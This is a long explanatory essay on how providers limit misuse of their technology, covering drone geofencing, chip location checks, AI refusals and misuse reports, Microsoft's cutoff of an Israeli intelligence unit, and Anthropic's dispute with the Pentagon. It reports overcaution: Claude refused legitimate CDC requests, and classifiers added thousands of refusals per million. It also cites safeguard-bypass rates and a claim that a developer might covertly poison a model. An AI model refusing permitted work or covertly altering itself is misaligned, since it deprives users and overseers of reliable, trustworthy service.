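DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, relied for years on software in its drones to limit where they could fly. The software compared the drone's satellite position with a map of restricted zones around places such as airports and prisons. The drone wouldn't take off inside a zone, and would stop at the edge of one, unless the pilot had permission to unlock it. In 2017 DJI extended the restricted zones to large parts of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using commercial drones to drop explosives. That restriction would also have grounded the drones of journalists and aid workers filming damage there.

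In January 2025, DJI removed most of these barriers in the United States. Its app now shows a warning based on the US aviation regulator's maps, and the pilot can dismiss it and fly on. DJI said the change returned control to operators, who bear the final responsibility, and that American rules had never required geofencing. It had already made a similar change in much of Europe. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the decision, which came days after a small DJI drone had hit and grounded a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles.

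DJI has a point about responsibility, since a pilot may have a good reason to fly near an airport and can ask the regulator for permission. But many of the pilots geofencing stopped were probably careless or ignorant of the rules, and a warning is weaker protection against them. The decision also shows that outsiders shouldn't rely much on a voluntary limit. DJI had advertised geofencing as a safety feature for a decade, but could remove it with a software update and without a regulator's approval.

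### Location checks in AI chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed giving chip makers six months to add a location check to the advanced chips they export, and requiring companies to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. These requirements would address the problem in the Blue Coat case, in which the equipment was already sending messages from Syria but nobody at the company checked where they came from.

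The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a reply within that time means the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, which reduces the limit to around 1,000 km. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was in neighbouring Malaysia and not in mainland China. A slow reply would prove much less, because a congested network also causes delays.

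Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has opposed building in "kill switches" and back doors, which it says would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit and damage trust in American technology. A location check can report a chip's position without being able to disable the chip, but it still raises the concern about trust. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had kill switches or back doors, and Ukraine's experience gives other buyers a reason to ask. By December 2025 Nvidia had developed location software that customers could choose to install. The software can help honest data centres find stolen chips, but smugglers have no reason to install it.

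Even a mandatory location check would reveal only where a chip is, but BIS's remote-access rule depends on who owns the company that rents the computing power. A chip in Malaysia that transcribes intercepted calls for a Chinese agency would pass the check.

### Trained refusals and the CDC

A developer can train a language model to decline certain requests. It collects examples of such requests, along with suitable replies, and trains the model on them until it is more likely to decline similar requests than to comply. Many developers also run classifiers, like those in OpenAI's safety stack, which they can update without retraining the language model.

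Both methods judge the text of a conversation, which is a poor indicator of who wrote it. For example, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose staff work to prevent the same harm the safeguard was meant to prevent.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives figures on this trade-off for classifiers designed to block help with chemical and biological weapons, among other dangers. In a test of 10,000 artificial attempts to get round the safeguards, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. These are unlikely to be spread evenly among users, and a virologist may get several in a day.

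A developer can reduce this problem by loosening the safeguards for customers whose identity it has checked, as Starlink's speed limit exempted Ukraine's military accounts. This is usually better than weakening them for everyone, but it makes the approved accounts more valuable to impostors and leaves out researchers at small or poor institutions who have nobody to vouch for them.

Refusals work against surveillance only when the request reveals its purpose. A developer can train a model to refuse to help track a named dissident, but not to refuse every request for a program that searches text for a phone number.

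### What misuse reports reveal

A company that hosts a model can also look for suspicious patterns across many requests. Automatic systems flag accounts, and investigators then examine what the users asked, when they worked and which other accounts behaved the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of the results.

OpenAI's February 2025 report described a group of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media. The users claimed that the tool collected posts about protests in Western countries and passed reports to Chinese authorities. They wrote in Chinese and worked during Chinese business hours, which helped investigators infer their location. OpenAI banned the accounts, but the tool seemed to run on a version of Meta's Llama, so the users lost access to ChatGPT without losing the surveillance system.

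In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning more accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user asked for help designing a tool that would scan social networks for political, ethnic or religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs and other people the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI found no sign that its models had carried out the monitoring, and its reports can't show whether anyone built the systems.

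A model's refusal may not stop an operation. In a case OpenAI published in February 2026, ChatGPT declined to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit reports implying that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI learned a good deal about the operation from these requests.

Anthropic's most detailed case from this period was a hacking campaign to spy on about 30 organisations. Its November 2025 report attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude to do most of the technical work. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the victims. This limited the campaign, but the attackers still broke into a small number of the targets.

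These reports are good evidence that monitoring a hosted model can catch real state-linked users, but very weak evidence about how many it misses. The companies choose which cases to publish and give no reliable estimate of how many there are in total. If the number of banned accounts doubles, misuse may have grown, or detection may have improved. The prominence of Chinese cases could likewise reflect where investigators looked, and it is weak evidence about agencies in friendly countries, some of which are paying customers.

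The published cases also tend to involve careless users, such as the people who said in their prompt that they wanted a warning system for Uyghur travel. An agency that asked only for a program to match two lists of names would look like an airline or a bank. Heavy use doesn't always expose users quickly either. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged more than 16 million messages with the model.

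An outsider can't work out the rate of undetected misuse from such figures, but a developer could measure part of it by having testers open accounts, pose as an agency's contractors and ask for surveillance tools in realistic ways. It could then publish the share of these attempts that its monitoring caught. The result would apply only to the disguises the testers thought of, and only to services whose traffic the developer can see, which excludes downloaded models and classified deployments like Claude Gov.

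## Investigating a customer and withdrawing service

A company that hosts a chatbot can look for suspicious requests, but a cloud storage provider usually promises not to open its customers' files. If it suspects that a customer is breaking its terms, it has to rely on its business records, what its staff know and what outsiders tell it. Microsoft used all three in 2025 before disabling some services to an Israeli intelligence unit, and it has published enough about the process for outsiders to judge parts of it.

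### Two reviews of the same customer

Unit 8200 is roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reports that Sariel won Nadella's support for a separate, customised area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit daily. Microsoft says Nadella attended for only ten minutes and the meeting was about cybersecurity.

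Microsoft first reviewed its work for the Israeli military after employees and news reports raised concerns about the war in Gaza. One of those reports, an AP investigation from February 2025, found that the military's use of Microsoft products had soared after Hamas's attack in October 2023 (AP, *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*). Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in a government cloud that other companies supplied.

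On 6 August, the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. They drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Three of the intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

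Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of such surveillance. The Israeli military said Microsoft was "not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it supplied the defence ministry with Azure cloud and AI services.

Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within the ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but never opened the customer's files. They found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

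This wording is more guarded than most of the news coverage. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025), for example, reported that Microsoft had determined the unit stored and analysed millions of Palestinian phone conversations. In his message, Smith doesn't name the unit or say what the files contained. Microsoft was apparently blunter in private. *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that the company told Israeli officials the unit had broken its terms by storing surveillance data on Azure.

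Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 without changing its factual findings. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft hasn't published any answer from the ministry.

### What a provider can infer without opening files

A cloud company's records contain a good deal of information about a customer, though most of it has more than one explanation.

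| Record | What it may suggest | A more ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of storage | Bulk collection of calls | Video, satellite images, backups |
| Location of storage | A wish to use capacity abroad | Lower prices, or protection against losing a data centre |
| Bills for speech and translation services | Processing of recorded conversations | Translating documents or public broadcasts |
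| Emails and support requests | The purpose, if someone mentions it | Technical questions that any large customer asks |

An investigator can use the reported volume of stored data to estimate how many hours of audio it could contain. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the volume in the Netherlands at up to 8,000 terabytes. If all of it were audio recorded at 128 kilobits per second, a common setting for music files, each hour would take up 57.6 megabytes, and 8,000 terabytes would hold about 139 million hours.

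The journalists seem to have used almost the same rate. They equated a larger figure, 11,500 terabytes, with roughly 200 million hours, or 57.5 megabytes an hour. But the result depends heavily on the assumed rate. Mobile networks often compress speech to about 12 kilobits per second, and at that rate 8,000 terabytes would hold nearly 1.5 billion hours. If the unit kept two copies of everything, either total would fall by half.

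An investigator can also compare the volume with the unit's reported goal of storing "a million calls an hour". If the average call lasted two minutes, a million calls would take up 1.92 terabytes at the higher rate. The unit would fill 8,000 terabytes in just under six months, so the reported volume is plausible for a project of that kind.

A volume of 8,000 terabytes is equally plausible for other projects. The Israeli military also uses cloud services to process drone video, satellite imagery and surveillance camera footage, according to Israel Hayom. Video at 5 megabits per second takes 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so about 400 cameras running day and night would fill 8,000 terabytes in a year. The data also may not all have belonged to Unit 8200. +972 Magazine describes the 11,500 terabytes as Israeli military data and says the unit's share can't be determined, since dozens of army units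 buy cloud services from Microsoft. Some later coverage omits this uncertainty. CTech's *Microsoft cuts off Israel's Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations*, for instance, says the unit amassed some 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls.

The volume of data a customer stores is much better evidence when an investigator combines it with other records. A signals-intelligence unit's job is to intercept communications, so a large audio archive in its account is far more likely to contain intercepted calls than the same archive in a bank's account. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit wasn't supposed to tell Microsoft exactly what it was storing. But it did tell executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary that it had run out of server space and that the files were audio. The source said it was easy to figure out from this what the files were.

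Microsoft could have settled the question by listening to some of the files. Its refusal is defensible for the same privacy reasons that count against scanning what customers send to a hosted model, but it gives customers who abuse the service the same privacy as everyone else.

When a provider can't verify what a customer's data contains, it can reasonably ask the customer to explain. If the available records strongly suggest a prohibited use, the provider can suspend the service unless the customer gives a convincing explanation. Microsoft's approach in September 2025 came close to this. The standard is demanding for the customer, since an intelligence agency may be unable to explain itself without revealing secrets. But losing a commercial cloud account isn't a criminal penalty, and a provider that required proof of what the data contained could almost never act.

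### Why the first review missed it

In May, Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see software on customers' own machines or in other companies' clouds. That doesn't explain why it missed the recorded calls, which were reportedly on its own servers. Smith said the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. That is fair for the contents of the files, but the records of storage in the Netherlands and the leaked documents were Microsoft's own.

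Part of the explanation may be that the first review relied on the people closest to the customer. Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use* cites people familiar with the later inquiry, who said it examined how employees in Tel Aviv "experienced conflicting loyalties" between the company and the military after October 2023. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. Some staff may also have been unable to speak freely. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that Microsoft is changing how it oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments. An employee with such a clearance might know what a customer is doing but be legally barred from telling head office.

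Microsoft also had a commercial reason not to investigate too thoroughly. +972 Magazine reports that, according to internal documents from 2023, the partnership was expected to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Nobody has shown that this influenced the May review, but the potential conflict of interest is a good reason for a company to keep its sales team out of such investigations.

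The journalists succeeded because they had two kinds of source, neither of which would have been as convincing alone. People in Israeli intelligence could say what the recordings were and how officers used them, and the Microsoft documents showed how much data there was and where it was stored. Employees and activists exposed the sales in the Polaroid and Blue Coat cases, so a developer should probably expect to hear about the most serious misuse of its technology from other people.

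Leaks are an unreliable way to detect misuse. The Guardian and its partners published their findings nearly four years after Sariel's meeting with Nadella, and only because people took considerable risks to talk to them. If the unit's staff had been more contented, the project might have stayed secret longer.

In June 2026, Microsoft announced changes in five areas. It is revising the checks it does before national security contracts, reviewing how it handles foreign clearances, and planning periodic reviews of how its policies apply when a project or political situation changes. It will also give employees more guidance, and they can already report concerns anonymously through a new channel, Trusted Technology Review.

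The reporting channel looks the most useful of these changes, since an engineer could have used it to report the audio files years earlier. But it is for employees, and the people who knew most about the recordings worked for the customer. Microsoft could open a similar channel to outsiders. The checks before a contract might also help, but much of what Microsoft describes is still under way. None of the changes lets Microsoft see what a customer stores.

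Microsoft supervised one part of its work for Israel much more closely. In the weeks after the October 2023 attack, it gave the government special help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. Reviewing each request was practical for a few weeks of emergency work, but a cloud company can't approve every file that a ministry uploads.

### What the cutoff achieved

The recordings were probably gone by the time Microsoft disabled the services. Smith's announcement came seven weeks after the Guardian's article, and Ynetnews cites the Guardian's report that the data was hastily moved out of the Netherlands after publication. Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* reports that, according to Israeli military officials, Unit 8200 had backed up its data in advance and lost nothing. The officials had an interest in making the cutoff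 look harmless, but their account is consistent with the Guardian's.

The reported destination for the recordings was Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented at the time, and Microsoft cites only public reporting for the ministry's apparent plan to use a competitor. It is unclear whether the recordings ever reached Amazon.

The military was already using Amazon for other surveillance work. *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* (Jerusalem Post, November 2026) summarises a Guardian investigation into a facial-recognition project. It says the military notified Amazon of the upload in early 2024, well before Microsoft's cutoff, so the upload wasn't a replacement for the lost service. AWS said it had no "visibility" into the work customers run in its cloud, and the military declined to discuss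 its contracts.

The cutoff may still have caused the unit some trouble. Israel Hayom expected the move to take time and technical effort and to make intelligence analysis less efficient for a while, but reported that analysts doubted it would paralyse the unit's intelligence gathering. There is no public evidence that the unit deleted any recordings or stopped collecting calls.

According to +972 Magazine, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, while Azure let it store those of millions of people. This suggests that the cloud greatly increased the scale of the surveillance. Yet one source said that buying servers and processors would have been significantly cheaper. If so, a refusal by every cloud company might have delayed the project until the army built its own data centre. That could have taken years, a much bigger effect than Microsoft could have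 had alone.

Critics said that Microsoft hadn't gone far enough. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes a spokesperson who complained that the company had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit" and left most of its contract with the military intact. In October 2025, Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) cited the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, which Microsoft endorses. Under these principles, a company should avoid contributing to abuses through any of its products.

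Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, Azure services and AI, including language translation. Translation was one of the four parts of the call-search system described earlier, and the ministry could in principle use it on calls stored elsewhere. Microsoft's terms would prohibit this use if it served mass surveillance, but the company would again have to infer it from business records. *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026), from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), praises Microsoft for acting at all but complains that the company hasn't explained exactly which services it suspended or fully disclosed what it found. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much access the unit lost.

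In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal for the company to assess how well its human rights due diligence works, The National reports. Human rights due diligence is a company's process for finding, preventing and answering for harm to people.

The episode had consequences inside the company. Alon Haimovich left his post as head of Microsoft Israel in 2026, along with several other managers. EFF took his departure as a signal that someone could lose their job for violating Microsoft's human rights commitments, but objected that the public shouldn't have to infer the connection. The signal was weaker than that, because he moved temporarily to running the company's French branch, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026).

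Globes also reports that Microsoft's image in Israel is at a low point and that more government bodies are moving their systems to Amazon and Google. The cutoff may have contributed, but many of these bodies would probably have moved anyway, because Microsoft had already lost the government's main cloud contract to those two companies.

### Project Nimbus

That contract is Project Nimbus, which Google and Amazon won in 2021. It is worth $1.2 billion, according to *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a later investigation by +972, Local Call and the Guardian that The Wire republished. The journalists obtained leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract.

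The Project Nimbus contract reportedly bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israeli government agencies, security services and military units use their clouds. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract* quotes the Guardian's report that the companies can't suspend Israel's access even if Israel has violated their terms of service. If so, Google or Amazon would break the contract by withdrawing service as Microsoft did. Microsoft could do this because it sold to the defence ministry on standard terms.

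Another reported clause covers cases where a foreign court or government demands Israeli data and may forbid the company to tell Israel. The Jerusalem Post describes a "winking mechanism" in which the company sends the finance ministry a payment whose amount is a code for the country that made the demand.

Israeli officials had worried for some time about pressure on cloud companies. According to +972 Magazine, a 2022 justice ministry opinion warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting services to Israel. From Israel's point of view, the Nimbus terms are a sensible precaution, because a government that runs its hospitals, tax system and army on rented computers has good reason to fear a sudden cutoff.

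Both companies deny evading legal obligations. Their denial answers the accusation about the coded payments better than the one about suspension, because a company can lawfully promise never to suspend a customer. They have given little further explanation. EFF says that neither company gave a substantive reply when EFF wrote to ask how they were keeping their human rights promises, and that Amazon didn't acknowledge the request.

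If the reports are accurate, Google and Amazon have lost their main sanction against a Nimbus customer that breaches their usage policies, because they can't suspend any of its services during the contract. They could still investigate the breach, complain about it and decline to renew. A published policy may not mention such exceptions, so an outsider who wants to know whether a cloud company can enforce its policy should ask about its right to suspend each large customer.

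The Nimbus terms also complicate the case for withdrawing. If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon under this contract, it left a provider that could cut off its service for one that had promised not to. Microsoft ended its own part in storing the recordings, which matters if complicity is the main concern, but it may also have given up the only leverage any cloud company had over them.

### Deleting the code

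Microsoft could disable one customer's subscriptions because they ran on its servers. A developer who has published code can only delete the public copy, as Seth Vargo did in September 2019. He had worked for Chef, whose software sets up and manages large numbers of servers, and had written a free add-on called Chef Sugar. When he learned that Chef had a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which was detaining migrants, he removed the add-on from the two public sites that distributed it.

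The deletion caused problems for Chef's customers, including many with no connection to immigration enforcement, because their systems fetched the add-on automatically. Chef soon restored it from an earlier copy, as the open-source licence allowed. Even without the restoration, ICE could have kept running any copy it already had, so Vargo's protest was more likely to disrupt uninvolved customers than ICE.

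It worked much better as publicity. Chef's chief executive, Barry Crist, at first defended the contract and said that the company shouldn't choose between government agencies. Within days, after protests from employees and other programmers, he announced that Chef would let its contracts with ICE and the US border agency expire over the following year, and Chef kept serving both agencies until then. He also promised to donate an amount equal to that year's revenue from the two agencies to charities helping families separated at the border.

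## When the developer's own government rejects the restriction

Microsoft could disable services to a foreign intelligence unit while losing only some business in Israel. A developer that restricts its own government risks much more, because that government can also shut it out of other companies' contracts and may have the legal power to force it to supply the product. The US government used or threatened both measures against Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

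### From a contract to an ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA) to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, by early 2026 the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's usage limits for two years without calling them a security risk.

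The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged draft wording by email. Amodei wrote on 15 January that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company wasn't second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations.

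Hegseth had issued his "any lawful use" order six days earlier, in a memorandum where he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The order made the standard that Anthropic disputed a rule for all suppliers, which left Michael less room to grant the company an exception.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic didn't accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with any agency. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

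### The threat to compel supply

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers'. President Trump used it in 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators. Anthropic was already supplying Claude, so Hegseth would have been using the Act to change the terms of supply, which is much less familiar.

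Anthropic would have had a decent defence. The regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. Much would also have depended on what the government demanded. Deleting two clauses from a contract requires no engineering, but retraining Claude to stop refusing certain requests would have forced Anthropic's staff to build something new. The company could then have objected, as Daniel Bernstein did over encryption, that the government was interfering with what the company writes.

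None of this reached a court, because the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of a ban by 27 February, according to Lawfare. Judge Lin later used the threat as evidence against the government, reasoning that Hegseth had treated Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. That reasoning is slightly unfair to him, since an army that depends on a supplier it distrusts might sensibly want to remove either the restrictions or the supplier. But if Hegseth really feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models, forcing the company to supply them made no sense.

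### The ban and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for unrelated work, such as answering customers' emails.

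Several agencies complied within hours. GSA suspended Claude on the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked access. The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use a Claude model.

The Pentagon wrote down its reasons afterwards. Michael finished a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about the determination on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Anthropic about the latest contract wording and said, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it didn't receive the determination itself until 19 March.

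Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers of information technology. Both require a finding that no less drastic measure is reasonably available, but they define a supply chain risk differently. The two courts' opinions set out these definitions, with the newer one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
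|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2011, for national security systems | 2018, for federal information technology |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court that heard Anthropic's case | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
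| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. It estimated that the measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company because they were worried about the consequences of working with it.

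In the early rulings, Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

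In court, the government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic, which was the broadest part of the ban. It also said that the § 3252 designation would let a contractor use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general coding tool for writing Pentagon software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But before Lin suspended the ban, many defence contractors had begun looking for ways to stop relying on Anthropic.

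### The Pentagon's case

A commander needs to know that a tool will work and that nobody outside the chain of command can stop it. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

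Suppose missiles are approaching a base and the only response fast enough would break the rule on autonomous weapons. The officer in charge has seconds to act and can't wait for an executive to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any operational control beyond its usage limits, and Anthropic presumably meant the call as a way to relax those limits. But on Michael's account, someone at Anthropic would still have decided whether to allow the response.

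The limits could make users hesitate even without a phone call. An analyst might not know whether a search counted as mass surveillance, or whether the model would refuse to run it. The government cited Claude's refusals at the CDC. These were fairly weak evidence because they involved the commercial version, but they showed that a refusal could surprise a government user doing legitimate work.

The Pentagon also relied on the Anthropic executive's comment about Claude's use in a military operation, a use it said the existing terms clearly permitted. Press reports in February 2026 linked the comment to the January raid in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and said the executive had raised the matter with Palantir, whose software the military used to run Claude. The court record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or objected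 to the job itself. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Although asking about an operation doesn't block it, an officer planning the next one might reasonably wonder what Anthropic would do if the answer didn't satisfy it.

The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She said the Pentagon used the designation because it had to act quickly. The government also argued in Lin's court that declining to buy from Anthropic wouldn't be enough, since Claude reaches the Pentagon inside other companies' products. That argument is probably its best reason for using a supply chain law, although Michael's memorandum didn't mention it.

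A supplier has no right to a Pentagon contract, as the Justice Department said in a filing summarised by MLex's *Anthropic won't be irreparably harmed by risk designation, US government says* (2026). If the Pentagon had simply let its agreement with Anthropic end and hired another supplier, Anthropic would have had little to complain about.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of Claude in individual cases. On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude couldn't yet reliably select and attack targets on its own, and that a mistake could be very grave. This resembles an aircraft maker's warning that a plane isn't safe above a certain speed, which few people would call a veto over the air force.

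The comparison works less well for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which is a point about reliability. But it also argued that existing law hadn't caught up with what AI makes possible. That is a policy judgment, and elected officials have a better claim to make it than Anthropic does.

Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit that if the government didn't trust Claude, it could just stop doing business with the company, according to Axios. After the ban, Anthropic offered to keep providing its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, for as long as the Pentagon needed to switch. The offer was a good answer to the fear of a sudden cutoff, though it did less for contractors who had built Claude into their own products.

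Many people with no stake in Anthropic's sales supported it in court. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in the Clearinghouse case database, lists briefs from former service secretaries, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. It lists one brief for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. The number of briefs doesn't show which side is right, but the officers' support is notable because the case concerns the needs of military command.

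One supporter, a think tank called the Foundation for American Innovation, argued that Congress had defined supply chain risk in technical terms in the 2018 law and preferred reducing risks to banning suppliers. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. If the government can designate a company a security risk for negotiating hard, the company's competitors will learn to accept whatever terms the government offers, including terms they think are dangerous.

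### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. But she ruled on 27 August that it had gone much further and violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government.

Much of Lin's evidence came from the officials' own words. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government answered that it took the measures because Anthropic refused the contract term, and that it would have done so even if Anthropic had refused silently. But its lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin pointed out that, by that reasoning, Anthropic couldn't have avoided the designation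 even by signing.

That is a strong reply. Lin also found nothing to support the further argument the government could make, that the refusal revealed an attitude that made sabotage more likely. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, negotiated politely for months and offered to help with its own replacement, which does not suggest that it was about to corrupt its software.

She also held that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in § 3252. She read an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system as one who acts covertly, whereas Anthropic had put its terms in a contract. The government had dropped Michael's claim about deployed models and now relied on the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a later one. Lin answered that many defence software suppliers could do the same.

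The Pentagon had also skipped legally required steps. It didn't discuss any less drastic options in its notices to Congress. Its regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. A different official might have noticed that the main technical claim was wrong.

Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. Her order leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

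### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation under § 4713. The law's phrase "any person" is broader than "an adversary", but Anthropic argued that the rest of the definition still implied bad intent because it begins with sabotage and malicious functions.

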